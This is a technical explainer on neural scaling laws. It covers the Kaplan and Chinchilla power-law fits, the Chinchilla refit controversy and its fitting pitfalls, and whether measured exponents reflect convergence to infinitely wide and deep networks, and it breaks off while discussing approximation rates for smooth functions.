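# Power-law fits to neural scaling and whether they hold for infinitely wide and deep networks

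## What is being fitted, and what an infinite network is

A neural scaling law is an empirical relation between a neural network's size, the amount of training data and the network's error on new data. Over the range researchers have measured, error falls roughly as a power of size, so each tenfold increase in size shrinks the part of the error that depends on size by the same factor. A separate branch of mathematics studies networks of infinite width and depth, whose training theorists can sometimes describe exactly. Some theorists suspect that the measured power law describes how fast finite networks approach an infinite one.

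### The fitted curve

Most of the evidence comes from language models, which predict text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. The loss is the average prediction error on text outside the training set. For language models it is the cross-entropy, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over many tokens and measured in nats. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one half has a loss of ln 2, or 0.69 nats per token. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, for which giving every token equal probability would give a loss of about 10.8 nats per token.

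The other side of the relation contains N, the number of parameters (the numerical weights that training adjusts), and D, the number of training tokens. The networks are transformers, a type of residual network in which a list of numbers passes through a stack of blocks and each block adds a small update to it. The length of the list is the width n, the number of blocks is the depth L, and each block has an inner layer with hidden width m. Kaplan and colleagues put N at about 12Ln² for a standard transformer, where m is four times n, leaving out the table that turns tokens into lists of numbers. A model with 48 blocks and width 1,600 therefore has about 1.5 billion parameters.

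Theorists usually state their rates in n or L, while fits to real models use N, so we need the formula to compare their exponents. N grows in proportion to depth and to the square of width. An error that shrinks as 1/n therefore shrinks only as N^(−1/2) at fixed depth, and as N^(−1/3) if depth grows in proportion to width.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 language models and fitted their final losses with

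loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

The fit determines the five constants E, A, B, α and β. E is the loss floor, which remains however large N and D become. Hoffmann and colleagues identify it with the entropy of natural text, the unpredictability that remains even for an ideal predictor. The term A/N^α is the extra loss of a perfectly trained transformer with N parameters compared with that ideal predictor. The term B/D^β is the further loss from training for a finite number of steps on a finite sample. The exponents determine how quickly these two terms shrink. With α = 0.5, a hundredfold increase in N divides A/N^α by 10, but with α = 0.1 it divides it by only about 1.6.

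A pure power law is a straight line on log-log axes, because log(A/N^α) = log A − α log N. The floor spoils this. Suppose that data is unlimited and that E = 2, A = 10 and α = 0.5:

| N | Loss | Loss minus floor |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.00 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 2.10 | 0.10 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.01 | 0.01 |

The last column falls tenfold for every hundredfold increase in N, which is a straight line of slope 0.5 on log-log axes. The raw loss has a slope of 0.077 between the first two rows and 0.0095 between the last two, so its curve becomes nearly flat. In general, the local slope of the raw loss is α multiplied by the fraction of the loss above the floor. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, also says the log-log line appears only after the floor is subtracted, and treats the whole form as a local empirical model, not a universal theorem. With limited data, a curve in N levels off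 at E + B/D^β, so the analyst has to subtract this larger sum.

Kaplan and colleagues fitted their power laws without a floor and obtained an exponent of 0.076 for N, although they noted that the loss has to flatten out before it reaches zero. An exponent for the raw loss is a different quantity from an exponent for the loss above a floor, and it is easy to make the mistake of comparing them with each other, or with a theoretical rate, without converting them.

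### Networks of unlimited size

An infinite network is a mathematical limit of finite networks. Consider networks that share one design and training rule but have widths of 100, 1,000, 10,000 and so on. If their predictions on a fixed input converge as width grows, the predictor they converge to is the infinite-width limit. The infinite-depth limit is defined the same way, with more and more blocks, and in a joint limit width and depth grow together.

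The behavior of an infinitely wide network depends on how its weights, output and learning rate are scaled with width. A neuron in a wide network adds up n inputs, and if these have random signs, the sum has a typical size of √n, which grows without bound. Initial weights must therefore be smaller in wider networks, in proportion to n^(−1/2). This rule is generally accepted, but *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) explains that the output layer can be scaled differently. If the designer divides the sum of the n neurons' contributions by √n, a coordinated change of size 1/√n in each neuron changes the output by n × (1/√n) × (1/√n) = 1, so the network can fit its data while each neuron barely changes. If the designer divides by n instead, each neuron has to change by an amount of order one to produce the same effect. Dividing by √n leads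 to a kernel limit, in which internal features stay fixed during training, while dividing by n leads to a feature-learning limit, in which they keep changing. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, has to follow a matching rule, or the updates vanish or explode as n grows.

Depth poses the same problem. If each block adds a copy of the running state to that state, the state doubles each time, and ten blocks multiply it by 1,024. If each block's contribution is instead scaled by 1/L, where L is the number of blocks, the total multiplication is (1 + 1/L)^L, which is 2.594 for 10 blocks, 2.705 for 100 and 2.717 for 1,000, approaching 2.718. This factor works when the updates all point in the same direction. Updates with random signs mostly cancel, so 1/L would suppress them entirely in the limit, whereas 1/√L preserves them. According to Simon and colleagues, the state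 changes smoothly from block to block with 1/L and wanders as in a random walk with 1/√L. Transformers under the two rules converge to qualitatively different solutions, and Simon and colleagues consider it unclear which limit is more important to study. The term "infinite network" is therefore not well defined until the scaling rule is stated.

### Three claims that need separate support

An argument that runs from infinite networks to the future of the power law has three parts:

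1. As networks grow under a stated rule, they converge to a definite limit.
2. The gap between the finite network and the limit closes as a power of size.
3. The exponent that researchers fit to real models is that power.

The first claim does not imply the second. Here are three gaps, all of which shrink to zero as n grows:

| n | 1/ln n | n^(−1/2) | e^(−n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.000045 |
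| 100 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 4 × 10^(−44) |
| 1,000 | 0.14 | 0.032 | 5 × 10^(−435) |
| 1,000,000 | 0.072 | 0.001 | zero for any purpose |

Only the middle column is a power law. The logarithmic gap has a local slope of 1/ln n, which falls towards zero as n grows, so no positive exponent fits it indefinitely. The exponential gap has a local slope of n, so it eventually shrinks faster than any power law.

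Both kinds of behaviour can also arise in ordinary networks. *A Qualitative Test-Risk Mechanism for Scaling Behavior in Normalized Residual Networks* (2026) analyses a residual network that grows block by block, under the assumption that each successful addition removes at least c·Δ^(1+s) from the remaining loss gap Δ. When s is zero, each such block removes at least a fixed fraction of the gap, which therefore decays exponentially. With c = 0.1, for example, ten blocks leave at most 35 per cent of it. When s is positive, progress slows as the gap narrows, and the guarantee weakens to a power law in the number of blocks, with exponent 1/s. The gap tends to zero in both cases, and the assumed value of s determines which guarantee applies.

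The step from the second claim to the third can also fail, because a power law may hold only at sizes larger than anyone has measured. For example, a gap of n^(−1/2) + 10/n has an eventual exponent of 0.5, because the second term shrinks faster. But a power law fitted to its values at n = 10 and n = 100 has an exponent of 0.82, so someone who fitted only that range would report the wrong rate even from noiseless data.

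### A scaling law as a rate of convergence

In June 2026, in a talk at a University of Warwick workshop titled *Feature Learning in the Proportional Depth-Width Limit*, Mufan Li asked whether the scaling law follows from the rate at which trained networks converge as training compute goes to infinity. In this framing, the networks are points in a space, indexed by compute, and the loss is a function that assigns a number to each point. Li gave two older examples from mathematics in which a power law does arise this way.

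The central limit theorem is one example of power-law convergence. The sum of n independent random quantities with mean zero and variance one, divided by √n, has a distribution that approaches the normal curve as n grows. The error is the largest vertical distance between the two cumulative distributions. For fair coin tosses scored +1 and −1, it is about 0.040 after 100 tosses and 0.0040 after 10,000, so it falls as n^(−1/2). The same rate holds as an upper bound whenever the average of |X|³ is finite, where X is one of the quantities being added. Convergence is slower for variables with heavier tails, meaning more frequent extreme values. In Li's general version, the error goes as n^(−α), where α is the largest value up to 1/2 for which the average of |X|^(2+2α) is finite. If averages exist only up to the power 2.5, α is 1/4.

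These sums all converge to the normal distribution, but the exponent of the convergence rate depends on the terms being added. If we assume only that the terms have finite variance, the central limit theorem still holds but doesn't imply a power-law rate. The rates are upper bounds on the error, which is zero at every n if the terms are themselves normal.

Li's other analogy is the step-by-step solution of a differential equation. The rate of change of x is b(t, x), where the dependence on time t represents an outside forcing. Euler's method cuts the time interval into n steps of length h, and each step moves x by h times the value of b at the start of the step. Suppose the forcing is rough, so that over a short time h it can change by as much as h^α, with α between 0 and 1. A smaller α means a rougher forcing. Because each step ignores changes in the forcing during that step, its value of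 b can be off by up to h^α, which adds an error of up to h × h^α to x. There are about 1/h steps, so the errors add up to h^α, which scales as n^(−α). In Li's simulations, with up to 100,000 steps, forcings with α of 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75 gave fitted slopes of 0.250, 0.500 and 0.750. A residual network closely resembles this method, since each block adds a small update to a running state. The multiplication by (1 + 1/L)^L above is also Euler's method, applied to an equation with no rough forcing, and its error falls as 1/L.

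Two methods with the same limit can converge to it at different rates. *On the performance of the randomized Euler scheme for nonlinear ODEs* (Bochacik, Fober and Przybyłowicz, 2026) evaluates the forcing at a random moment within each step instead of at its start. The individual errors are as large as before, but they now average to zero and partly cancel. A sum of n such errors grows as √n rather than n, so the total error falls from order h^α to order h^(α+1/2), provided that b depends smoothly enough on x. The equation and its exact solution are unchanged. If the analogy carries over, two architectures could share an infinite limit and still scale differently.

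The same experiments show the problem with the third claim in a setting where the theory is known. For a linear equation with α = 0.3, Bochacik and colleagues measured errors for n between 8 and 8,192 steps. The theoretical exponents are 0.3 for the ordinary method and 0.8 for the randomised one, but the fitted slopes were 0.389 and 0.864. At least for the ordinary method, part of the discrepancy arises because the forcing is rough only down to a certain scale, and the finest grids come close to that scale. The forcing is a sum of ever finer zigzags, which Bochacik and colleagues cut off after fifteen terms. With many more steps, it would look smooth and the error would fall as 1/n, so the power law near 0.3 holds only over a limited, though wide, range of n.

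Two problems keep these analogies from being a real scaling law. Li's tutorial notes from the same workshop, *Proportional Scaling Limit*, raise one of them, which is whether the loss converges at the same rate, n^(−α), as the networks. It may not. If the limit already has the lowest possible loss, a smooth loss surface is flat to first order near it, so an error of 0.1 in the predictor typically raises the loss by something like 0.01, and the exponent doubles to 2α.

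Compute also depends on data. Li estimates it as proportional to width² × depth × batch size × training steps, where batch size is the number of examples per step. Following a compute curve to infinity would mean increasing all four together, whereas most of the existing theory takes only width and depth to infinity and leaves data and training finite. People fit scaling laws in the regime where models of different sizes perform differently. According to Blake Bordelon's abstract in the University of Warwick's *Programme*, exact limits of this type fail to capture that regime because they assume far more parameters than training data.

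Simon and colleagues use the name "Discretization Hypothesis" for the general belief that finite networks are noisy approximations to infinite ones. They regard it as the tacit basis of much work on large models, but say that nobody has yet made it precise or proved it. They also report that no existing framework can reliably predict the fitted exponents across realistic settings, so Li's question remains open.

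The answer matters to forecasters because they extend these curves to models nobody has built. As Hoffmann and colleagues point out, a developer can usually afford to train a very large model only once, so its size has to be chosen using results from smaller ones. Such extrapolation depends on the shape of the curve well outside the data. For example, a power law drawn through the values of 1/ln n at n = 10^6 and n = 10^8 is off by about 1 per cent at 10^7, an error few experiments would detect. At 10^16 it predicts a gap of 0.017, while the true value is 0.027.

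## How the curves are fitted and what they say about infinite size

### Two formulas

The two best-known scaling laws for language models predict different losses at infinite size. The loss falls to zero in the 2020 law and to 1.69 nats per token in the 2022 law.

Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens of web text. For models with plenty of data, they fitted the loss as (N_c/N)^0.076, where N is the number of parameters and N_c is a constant of about 8.8 × 10^13. Doubling the number of parameters therefore multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.076), or about 0.95. For large models with limited data, they fitted the loss as (D_c/D)^0.095, where D is the number of training tokens and D_c is another constant. The first formula gives a loss of 1 nat at N_c parameters. Beyond that size, the predicted loss keeps falling towards zero,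 which would mean predicting every next token with certainty. Kaplan and colleagues expected the real loss to flatten out before reaching zero, but they saw no sign of this in their models and had no estimate of the loss at which it would happen.

They also combined the two laws into one:

loss = [(N_c/N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c/D]^α_D

Here α_N and α_D are the exponents for model size and data. A joint fit gave 0.076 and 0.103. When N or D goes to infinity, the formula reduces to the single-variable law for the other. Kaplan and colleagues also wanted the effect of finite data to shrink as 1/D at very large D, as sampling noise usually does, though they acknowledged weaker theoretical support for this requirement. The formula adds the size and data terms before raising the sum to a power, so the benefit of extra data depends on model size.

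Hoffmann and colleagues dropped the outer power and added a constant floor, E. Fitting E + A/N^α + B/D^β gave them E = 1.69, A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28. Researchers call this the Chinchilla law, after the 70-billion-parameter model they trained on 1.4 trillion tokens to test their results.

The Chinchilla exponent for N is more than four times Kaplan's, but much of the difference comes from the floor, which flattens the raw loss. With unlimited data, the raw loss on the Chinchilla curve has a local slope of 0.08 at 300 million parameters, close to Kaplan's 0.076. The agreement is only rough, because the slope falls from 0.17 at 10 million parameters to 0.06 at 1 billion. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) checked the effect on six Pythia models, all trained on 300 billion tokens. Leaving out the floor nearly halved the exponent and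 made the squared error of the fit almost ten times larger.

The definition of N also affects the best way to use a fixed amount of training compute C, which is about 6ND. Kaplan and colleagues left out the embedding table, which turns tokens into lists of numbers, and found that the best model size grows as C^0.73, so most of any extra compute should go into a larger model. Hoffmann and colleagues counted the table and found that N and D should grow at about the same rate. Barkeshli and colleagues got both results from the same two-layer transformers. The best size grew as C^0.74 when they left the table out, and at nearly the same rate as the data when they included it.

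### Fitting five numbers

The raw material of a fit is a list of finished training runs, each with its N, its D and its final loss. The procedure that Hoffmann and colleagues introduced has become the standard one:

1. Pick trial values for the five constants and compute the predicted loss of every run.
2. For each run, take the logarithm of the predicted loss minus the logarithm of the measured loss. A residual of 0.01 is an error of about 1 per cent, whether the loss is 2 or 5.
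3. Turn each residual r into a penalty with the Huber function, which is r²/2 when |r| is at most δ and δ(|r| − δ/2) when it is larger, with δ = 0.001. Add up the penalties.
4. Adjust the constants with L-BFGS, a standard algorithm that moves downhill on the total penalty until it stops improving.
5. Repeat from a grid of 4,500 starting points and keep the best result.

The Huber function limits the influence of runs that fall far from the curve. A run that is off by 10 per cent adds about ten times as much to the penalty as one that is off by 1 per cent, whereas under ordinary least squares it would add a hundred times as much. Hoffmann and colleagues found that a larger δ made the curve follow the small models too closely and predict large held-out runs poorly. The fit needs many starting points because the penalty has several local minima, and L-BFGS finds only one from each starting point.

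Even so, the standard procedure doesn't guarantee that its best result is close to the true minimum. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) presents a slower search that does. It divides the space of constants into boxes, computes the lowest penalty that any point in each box could have, and discards boxes that can't beat the best fit so far. On four published sets of training runs, the standard procedure with a comparable starting grid ended with a penalty between 2 and 180 per cent above the minimum.

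### The replication of the Chinchilla fit

The original Chinchilla fit had this kind of problem. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered the original losses from a scatter plot in the original paper. The position of each dot gave the model size and compute, and its colour gave the loss to within about 0.01. They excluded five runs with unusually high losses, all trained on very little data for their model size, and refitted the remaining 240. Barkeshli and colleagues fitted the same points again in 2026 and got almost the same constants.

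| Fit | E | A | α | B | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, as published | 1.69 | 406.4 | 0.34 | 410.7 | 0.28 |
| 2022, before rounding | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 0.3392 | 410.7 | 0.2849 |
| 2024 replication | 1.8172 | 482.0 | 0.3478 | 2,085 | 0.3658 |
| 2026 refit | 1.8172 | 477.8 | 0.3473 | 2,144 | 0.3672 |

Besiroglu and colleagues found two causes for the discrepancy. The first was that β had been rounded from 0.2849 to 0.28, which raises the data term by about 13 per cent at 100 billion tokens because D is so large. The second was that the optimiser, L-BFGS, stopped before it reached the minimum. Hoffmann and colleagues had averaged the penalties over the runs instead of adding them, which made every improvement look tiny. Hoffmann's team confirmed this.

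The early stopping also made the error bars far too narrow. Analysts usually estimate uncertainty by refitting the curve to many random resamples of the runs and measuring how much the results vary. These refits also stopped early, so their estimates barely moved from their starting values. Hoffmann and colleagues reported an interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for a, the exponent in the rule that the best model size grows as C^a. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such a narrow interval would require about 600,000 training runs. Their own estimate was 0.51, with a standard error of about 0.02. A separate reconstruction from 115 points, in *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026), gave a value of about 0.50 and an interval about 0.045 wide.

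The faulty fit had also made the additive formula look inconsistent with Hoffmann and colleagues' other two methods. The 2022 constants imply that a model of Chinchilla's size should get about 70 training tokens per parameter, but they had used 20, following those methods. The refitted constants also give about 20.

### What the runs leave open

Each set of constants predicts the loss of a network of any size. The table below shows these predictions in nats per token. The largest models in the fit had about 16 billion parameters, so only the first two columns are within the range of sizes that Hoffmann and colleagues trained.

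| Fit | N = 1 billion, D = 20 billion | N = 10 billion, D = 200 billion | N = 70 billion, D = 1.4 trillion | Infinite N and D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, as published | 2.58 | 2.13 | 1.94 | 1.69 |
| 2022, before rounding | 2.53 | 2.11 | 1.92 | 1.69 |
| 2026 refit | 2.53 | 2.13 | 1.97 | 1.82 |

At Chinchilla's size, the published curve gives a loss of 1.94 nats and the refit gives 1.97, a difference of 0.03 nats, or about 2 per cent. At infinite size, they differ by 0.13 nats. The training runs therefore determine the loss at Chinchilla's size much more precisely than the loss at infinite size.

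At 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens, the size term is 0.36 nats in both the unrounded 2022 fit and the refit. The data term is 0.48 nats in the 2022 fit and 0.35 in the refit, but the 2022 fit's floor is lower by almost the same amount, so the two fits predict nearly the same loss. Over a limited range, a slowly shrinking term looks much like a constant, so a fit can shift loss between the data term and the floor with little effect on its predictions in that range.

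The 2022 fit had not converged and the refit matches the data significantly better, so the gap between 1.69 and 1.82 is not a measure of the floor's uncertainty. Besiroglu and colleagues give the floor a standard error of 0.03, which covers only the noise in the runs and assumes that the formula and the fitting choices are right. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) fitted the same additive formula to the same reconstructed runs, with δ = 0.05 and some of the runs held out for testing, and got a floor of 1.91, which is three standard errors from 1.82.

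The coefficients A and B are estimated even less precisely. The estimate of B is 2,085, with a standard error of 1,293. B is the value of the data term at D = 1, or one token, which is far smaller than any real training set. If β rises by 0.02, D^β at 20 billion tokens grows by a factor of 1.6, and B has to grow by the same factor to keep the curve in place. A and B therefore have little meaning apart from their exponents, and comparing their values across papers is mostly pointless.

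Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, tested the fit on noise-free artificial data with a squared-error penalty. The penalty was about 10^11 times more sensitive to a change in its steepest direction, which involves mainly the exponents, than in its flattest, which lies almost entirely along A and B. Part of this difference is a matter of units, because the coefficients are in the hundreds or thousands and the exponents are below one. They avoided this imbalance by searching only over α and β. Once the exponents are fixed, the formula is linear in E, A and B, so ordinary least squares gives the best values directly. This recovered all five constants almost perfectly. A better optimiser can therefore remove the numerical difficulty, but not the noise and limited range of real runs.

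Mlodozeniec and Frei measured how much the predictions of equally good fits can differ. For each of their four sets of runs, which included the Chinchilla reconstruction, they ran the standard procedure and then searched for other constants that gave an equal or lower penalty. They extended the resulting curves to 300 times the largest compute in the data, at 20 tokens per parameter. The predicted compute needed to reach a given loss differed by factors of 14 to 146 between the extremes. Some of this spread arose because the standard procedure stopped short of the minimum penalty. To exclude that effect, they made an artificial data set and kept only fits within 1 per cent of the minimum, and the factor was still about 75.

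These factors would look smaller if stated as losses. On the refitted Chinchilla curve, halving the loss above the floor takes about 49 times as much compute, so a modest disagreement about loss becomes a large one about compute. The difference in compute is what matters to a developer paying for it. Mlodozeniec and Frei treat each measured loss as exact, so their ranges leave out the variation between training runs.

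Many laboratories use parabolas instead of the five-constant fit. They choose several compute budgets and train models of different sizes at each one, giving larger models less data so that 6ND stays the same. Loss is high for models that are too small or too large for the budget, so the minimum of a parabola fitted to the points estimates the best size. The slope of a straight line fitted to the logarithms of best size and compute then gives the exponent a.

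The parabola only approximates the true curve, which rises more steeply on one side if α and β differ, so the lowest point of the fit moves away from the true optimum. Czech and colleagues tested this on noise-free data generated from the published Chinchilla formula. The estimated best number of tokens was too low by 0.3 per cent when the model sizes ranged from half to twice the optimum, and by 5.1 per cent when they ranged from a sixteenth to sixteen times the optimum. This bias was the same at every budget, so the estimate of a was still correct. When the centre of the size range was off by an amount that grew with compute, the estimate of a was wrong too. On the published runs for Meta's Llama 3, the parabola method gave a best number of tokens about 60 per cent higher than a fit of the full formula did, at the compute of the largest model. The two methods nearly agreed after Czech and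 colleagues removed budgets whose runs were badly centred or showed too little curvature.

Parabolas have a more basic limitation when used to study infinite size. In the additive law, a equals β/(α + β), so it depends only on the ratio of the two exponents. It is 0.5 whether both exponents are 0.5 or both are 0.1. The finding that N and D should grow together is probably the best-replicated result in this literature, but it gives no information about the loss floor and almost none about how fast the loss approaches it.

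### Whether size and data contribute separately

Hoffmann and colleagues interpret A/N^α and B/D^β as two separate errors on theoretical grounds. This interpretation requires the strong assumption that limited data raises the loss of a small model and a large model by exactly the same amount.

Barkeshli and colleagues tested this by fitting the Chinchilla runs one model size at a time, each with its own floor, coefficient and data exponent. If the additive formula held exactly, the data exponent would be the same at every size. It ranged from about 0.3 to 0.6, with a mean of 0.41 after they dropped two extreme values. The separate fits had about one sixth of the additive formula's squared error. They acknowledge that a better fit is unsurprising with so many more constants. However, a small neural network trained to predict the loss from N and D also did better than the additive formula on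 runs it had not seen, with nearly half the squared error. Too few runs had matching amounts of data to fit the size exponent separately at each amount.

Some of the variation in the data exponent is probably noise, because each fit uses only the runs of one model size. Barkeshli and colleagues found a much narrower range, from 0.48 to 0.55, in their own experiments with two-layer transformers. These values are also well above the 0.37 from the joint fit to the Chinchilla runs, so anyone comparing a theory with a measured data exponent has to choose among several.

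Videau and colleagues brought back the outer power from Kaplan's formula and kept the floor from Chinchilla's:

loss = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

With k = 1 this is the additive law. With k below 1, size and data interact, and a shortage of data raises the loss more for larger models. Suppose that k is 0.5 and that at some amount of data the data part inside the bracket is 0.09. For an infinitely large model the size part is zero, so limited data adds √0.09 = 0.3 to the loss. For a smaller model whose size part is 0.16, the same shortage raises the loss above the floor from √0.16 = 0.4 to √0.25 = 0.5, an increase of only 0.1.

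Before choosing this formula, Videau and colleagues looked for the interaction directly in Farseer, a public set of 404 training runs. They estimated how the benefit of extra parameters changes as the amount of data grows. Under any additive law this benefit would stay constant, whatever form the two terms take, but in the Farseer runs it grew with more data over most of the grid.

They then fitted both formulas to part of each data set and predicted the rest. The table gives the average error in per cent, with the additive law first and the coupled law second. SK-Grid is their own set of 134 runs.

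| Data | Within the fitted range | Larger N | Larger D | Far beyond both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farseer | 0.77 / 0.41 | 1.48 / 0.47 | 1.98 / 0.88 | 2.46 / 2.31 |
| SK-Grid | 0.81 / 0.33 | 0.83 / 0.39 | 1.44 / 0.58 | 5.17 / 0.70 |
| Farseer, code only | 0.28 / 0.24 | 0.93 / 0.67 | 0.60 / 0.26 | not tested |
| Chinchilla runs | 0.63 / 0.61 | 1.16 / 1.28 | 0.63 / 0.51 | not tested |

The coupled law does better in most of these tests, and by a wide margin on the first two data sets. The extra constant alone does not explain this, because a formula with nine constants did worse than the coupled law in almost every test. The fall from 5.17 to 0.70, the most striking result, comes from only three runs. On the Chinchilla runs the two laws fit about equally well, and the fitted k is 0.77, compared with 0.41 on Farseer and 0.31 on SK-Grid. So the additive law may describe the runs it was made for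 fairly well but describe others poorly. Videau and colleagues suspect that the training recipe is partly responsible, because the learning rate and batch size chosen at each N and D can strengthen or hide the interaction.

A k of 0.77 is also too close to 1 to explain the full spread of data exponents in the Chinchilla runs. Under the coupled law, the data exponent at a fixed model size should lie between kβ and β, so the highest could be at most 1.3 times the lowest, but Barkeshli and colleagues found that it was about twice the lowest.

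Replacing the additive law with the formula that includes k lowers the estimated loss floor from 1.75 to 1.14 on SK-Grid, from 1.91 to 1.85 on the Chinchilla runs, and from 0.45 to 0.03 on Farseer. Videau and colleagues don't take the Farseer figure to mean that the true floor is near zero. With k below 1, the part of the loss above the floor shrinks more slowly, so it can account for loss that must be included in the floor under the additive law. None of the runs is large enough for the loss to level off, so the data can't distinguish a constant from a slowly falling term.

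The exponents also change. With unlimited data, the coupled law reduces to E + A^k/N^(αk), so the exponent to compare with a theoretical rate is αk, not α. On Farseer, αk is about 0.13, while the additive law gives an exponent of 0.27. On SK-Grid, the values are about 0.23 and 0.34. If the fitted exponent is read as the rate at which networks approach an infinite limit, the choice between two reasonable formulas changes that rate by a factor of two on Farseer.

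The error attributed to a network's finite size depends even more on the formula. For a model with 1 billion parameters and unlimited data, the Farseer constants give a loss of about 0.6 under the additive law and 0.7 under the coupled law. Under the additive law, about 0.2 of the 0.6 is due to finite size and the rest is the floor, while under the coupled law nearly all of the 0.7 is due to finite size.

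## Approximation error and estimation error

Learning theorists define each source of error separately and derive how fast that error should shrink as the network or training set grows, rather than fitting a formula to finished training runs.

### Splitting the loss

Hoffmann and colleagues arrived at the form of their law in this way. Their derivation compares three predictors:

- f*, the ideal predictor, which gives each possible next token its true probability
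- f_N, the best transformer with N parameters, chosen with full knowledge of the distribution of text
- g, the transformer with N parameters that results from one pass over D training tokens

If L is a predictor's expected loss on new text, the loss of the trained model is

L(g) = L(f*) + [L(f_N) − L(f*)] + [L(g) − L(f_N)].

The added and subtracted terms cancel, so the equation holds for any network, data and training method. L(f*) is the Bayes risk, the lowest loss any predictor can reach, and corresponds to the floor E. The approximation error is the difference in loss between f_N and f*. If the ideal predictor has a loss of 1.8 nats, the best transformer of a given size has a loss of 2.1, and the trained one has a loss of 2.5, then the approximation error is 0.3 nats and the remaining 0.4 comes from training.

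That remainder combines estimation error and optimisation error. To separate them, we can add a fourth predictor, the N-parameter transformer with the lowest loss on the training tokens. The gap between this predictor and f_N is the estimation error, which arises because the training data is only a sample of text. Its gap from g is the optimisation error, which can be negative because a model whose training stops early may fit less of the sample's noise and do better on new text. Hoffmann and colleagues left the two errors combined because a single pass over the data doesn't normally minimise the training loss.

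The equation so far contains no power laws. The remainder can also depend on N, since both of the networks it compares have N parameters. The additive law therefore needs separate arguments that the approximation error is a power of N, that the remainder is a power of D, and that the remainder doesn't depend on N.

### The argument for the two exponents

Hoffmann and colleagues expect the approximation error to fall as N^(−1/2), citing Siegel and Xu's *Approximation Rates for Neural Networks with General Activation Functions* (2019), a study of two-layer networks. For the remainder, they treat training as one pass of stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the parameters slightly after each small batch of data, and they take the best general rate for such methods to be D^(−1/2). They argue that this rate depends on the smoothness of the loss and not on the number of parameters, so they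 let the remainder depend on D alone. They then fitted both exponents freely and got 0.34 for N and 0.28 for D; later refits gave 0.35 and 0.37. The shape of the formula thus came from theory, but the measured exponents did not match the theoretical ones. Hoffmann and colleagues noted that both of their fitted values were below one half and suggested that future models and training methods should try to raise them.

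The rate for two-layer networks comes from a sampling argument. Suppose the target function is an average over an infinite population of neurons, which makes it an infinitely wide two-layer network. If we draw n neurons at random and average them, the result differs from the target by about σ/√n, where σ measures how much individual neurons vary. Some set of n neurons must do at least as well as a typical random draw, so the best network of width n has error at most of this order.

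The argument applies only to functions that such an average can represent. Andrew Barron's condition requires the integral of |ω| times |F(ω)| over all frequencies ω to be finite, where F is the function's Fourier transform. This limits how much fast oscillation the function can contain. *Bounding Global and Local Compression Error of Signal Parameterizations* (2026) reports that Barron established such rates that don't depend on the number of inputs, and that Siegel and Xu extended them to more activation functions, the nonlinear functions that neurons apply to their inputs. However, the constant in front of the rate can grow quickly with the number of inputs.

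This rate is hard to carry over to transformers, even apart from the difference in architecture. Siegel and Xu count hidden neurons, not parameters. In a two-layer network with a fixed number of inputs, the number of parameters is proportional to the number of neurons, so the exponent is the same for both. In a transformer of fixed depth, the parameter count N grows as the square of the width n, so an error of n^(−1/2) would be N^(−1/4) in terms of parameters.

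The n^(−1/2) rate also describes the root-mean-square error of the function, whereas the scaling law describes the loss. *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020) shows that cross-entropy above its floor is quadratic in small errors of the predicted probabilities, so an error of n^(−1/2) in the function adds only about 1/n to the loss. N^(−1/2) is still a valid but loose upper bound for two-layer networks, and the natural exponent to compare with 0.35 is 1. The gap between theory and measurement is therefore wider than Hoffmann and colleagues' comparison suggests.

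An upper bound on the error implies a lower bound on the exponent. If text satisfied Barron's condition, two-layer theory applied, and training found the best network, the exponent would eventually have to be at least one half. Since the measured value is about 0.35, either at least one of these assumptions fails or the measured models are too small to show the eventual rate, and we can't tell which from the fit.

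Zhao describes approximation theory as the study of what networks can represent before training is considered. Even an exact rate for f_N would describe a network that training may never find. In *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning*, Rosenfeld (2021) used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, to test whether this matters. Rosenfeld trained a small network, the teacher, on one part of the photographs and used it to label another part, then trained students of different widths on subsets of the relabelled photographs. The largest student was eight times as wide as the teacher.

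Any student at least as wide as the teacher could represent it exactly, so such a student's approximation error was zero. The labels contained no noise, so the Bayes risk was zero too. Yet the error of students both smaller and larger than the teacher fell roughly as a power of the amount of data, then levelled off above zero. Rosenfeld attributes the power law to the random choice of examples each student sees, and the plateau to a failure of training.

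This experiment shows that a curve can level off for reasons other than randomness in the data. A fitted floor may therefore include some optimisation error, in which case E is higher than the entropy of text. This was one experiment on image classification, so it doesn't prove that approximation error is negligible in language models, although Rosenfeld suspects it stops mattering in large networks generally.

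The standard guarantee of the D^(−1/2) rate assumes a convex loss surface, which has a single valley, and neural networks don't have convex loss surfaces. On convex surfaces that curve strongly enough, the error can fall as fast as 1/D. The guarantee also includes constants for the size of the gradients and the distance from the starting point to the solution. Both can change with the number of parameters N, so the error may depend on N even though the rate doesn't.

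Even so, an exponent of 0.5 is close to the data exponents that Barkeshli and colleagues measured in their own two-layer transformers. The agreement is much closer than for the size exponent, but the theory allows any rate from very slow convergence to 1/D, so it doesn't really predict 0.5.

### Rates for smooth functions

Classical statistics gives different rates, which depend on the number of input variables d and on how smooth the target function is. If the function is s times differentiable, with bounded derivatives, we can approximate it by dividing the unit cube into N equal cells, each with side h = N^(−1/d), and fitting a simple polynomial in each. The number of parameters is then proportional to N. Inside a cell, the best polynomial has an error of about h^s, so the squared approximation error is about h^(2s), or N^(−2s/d).

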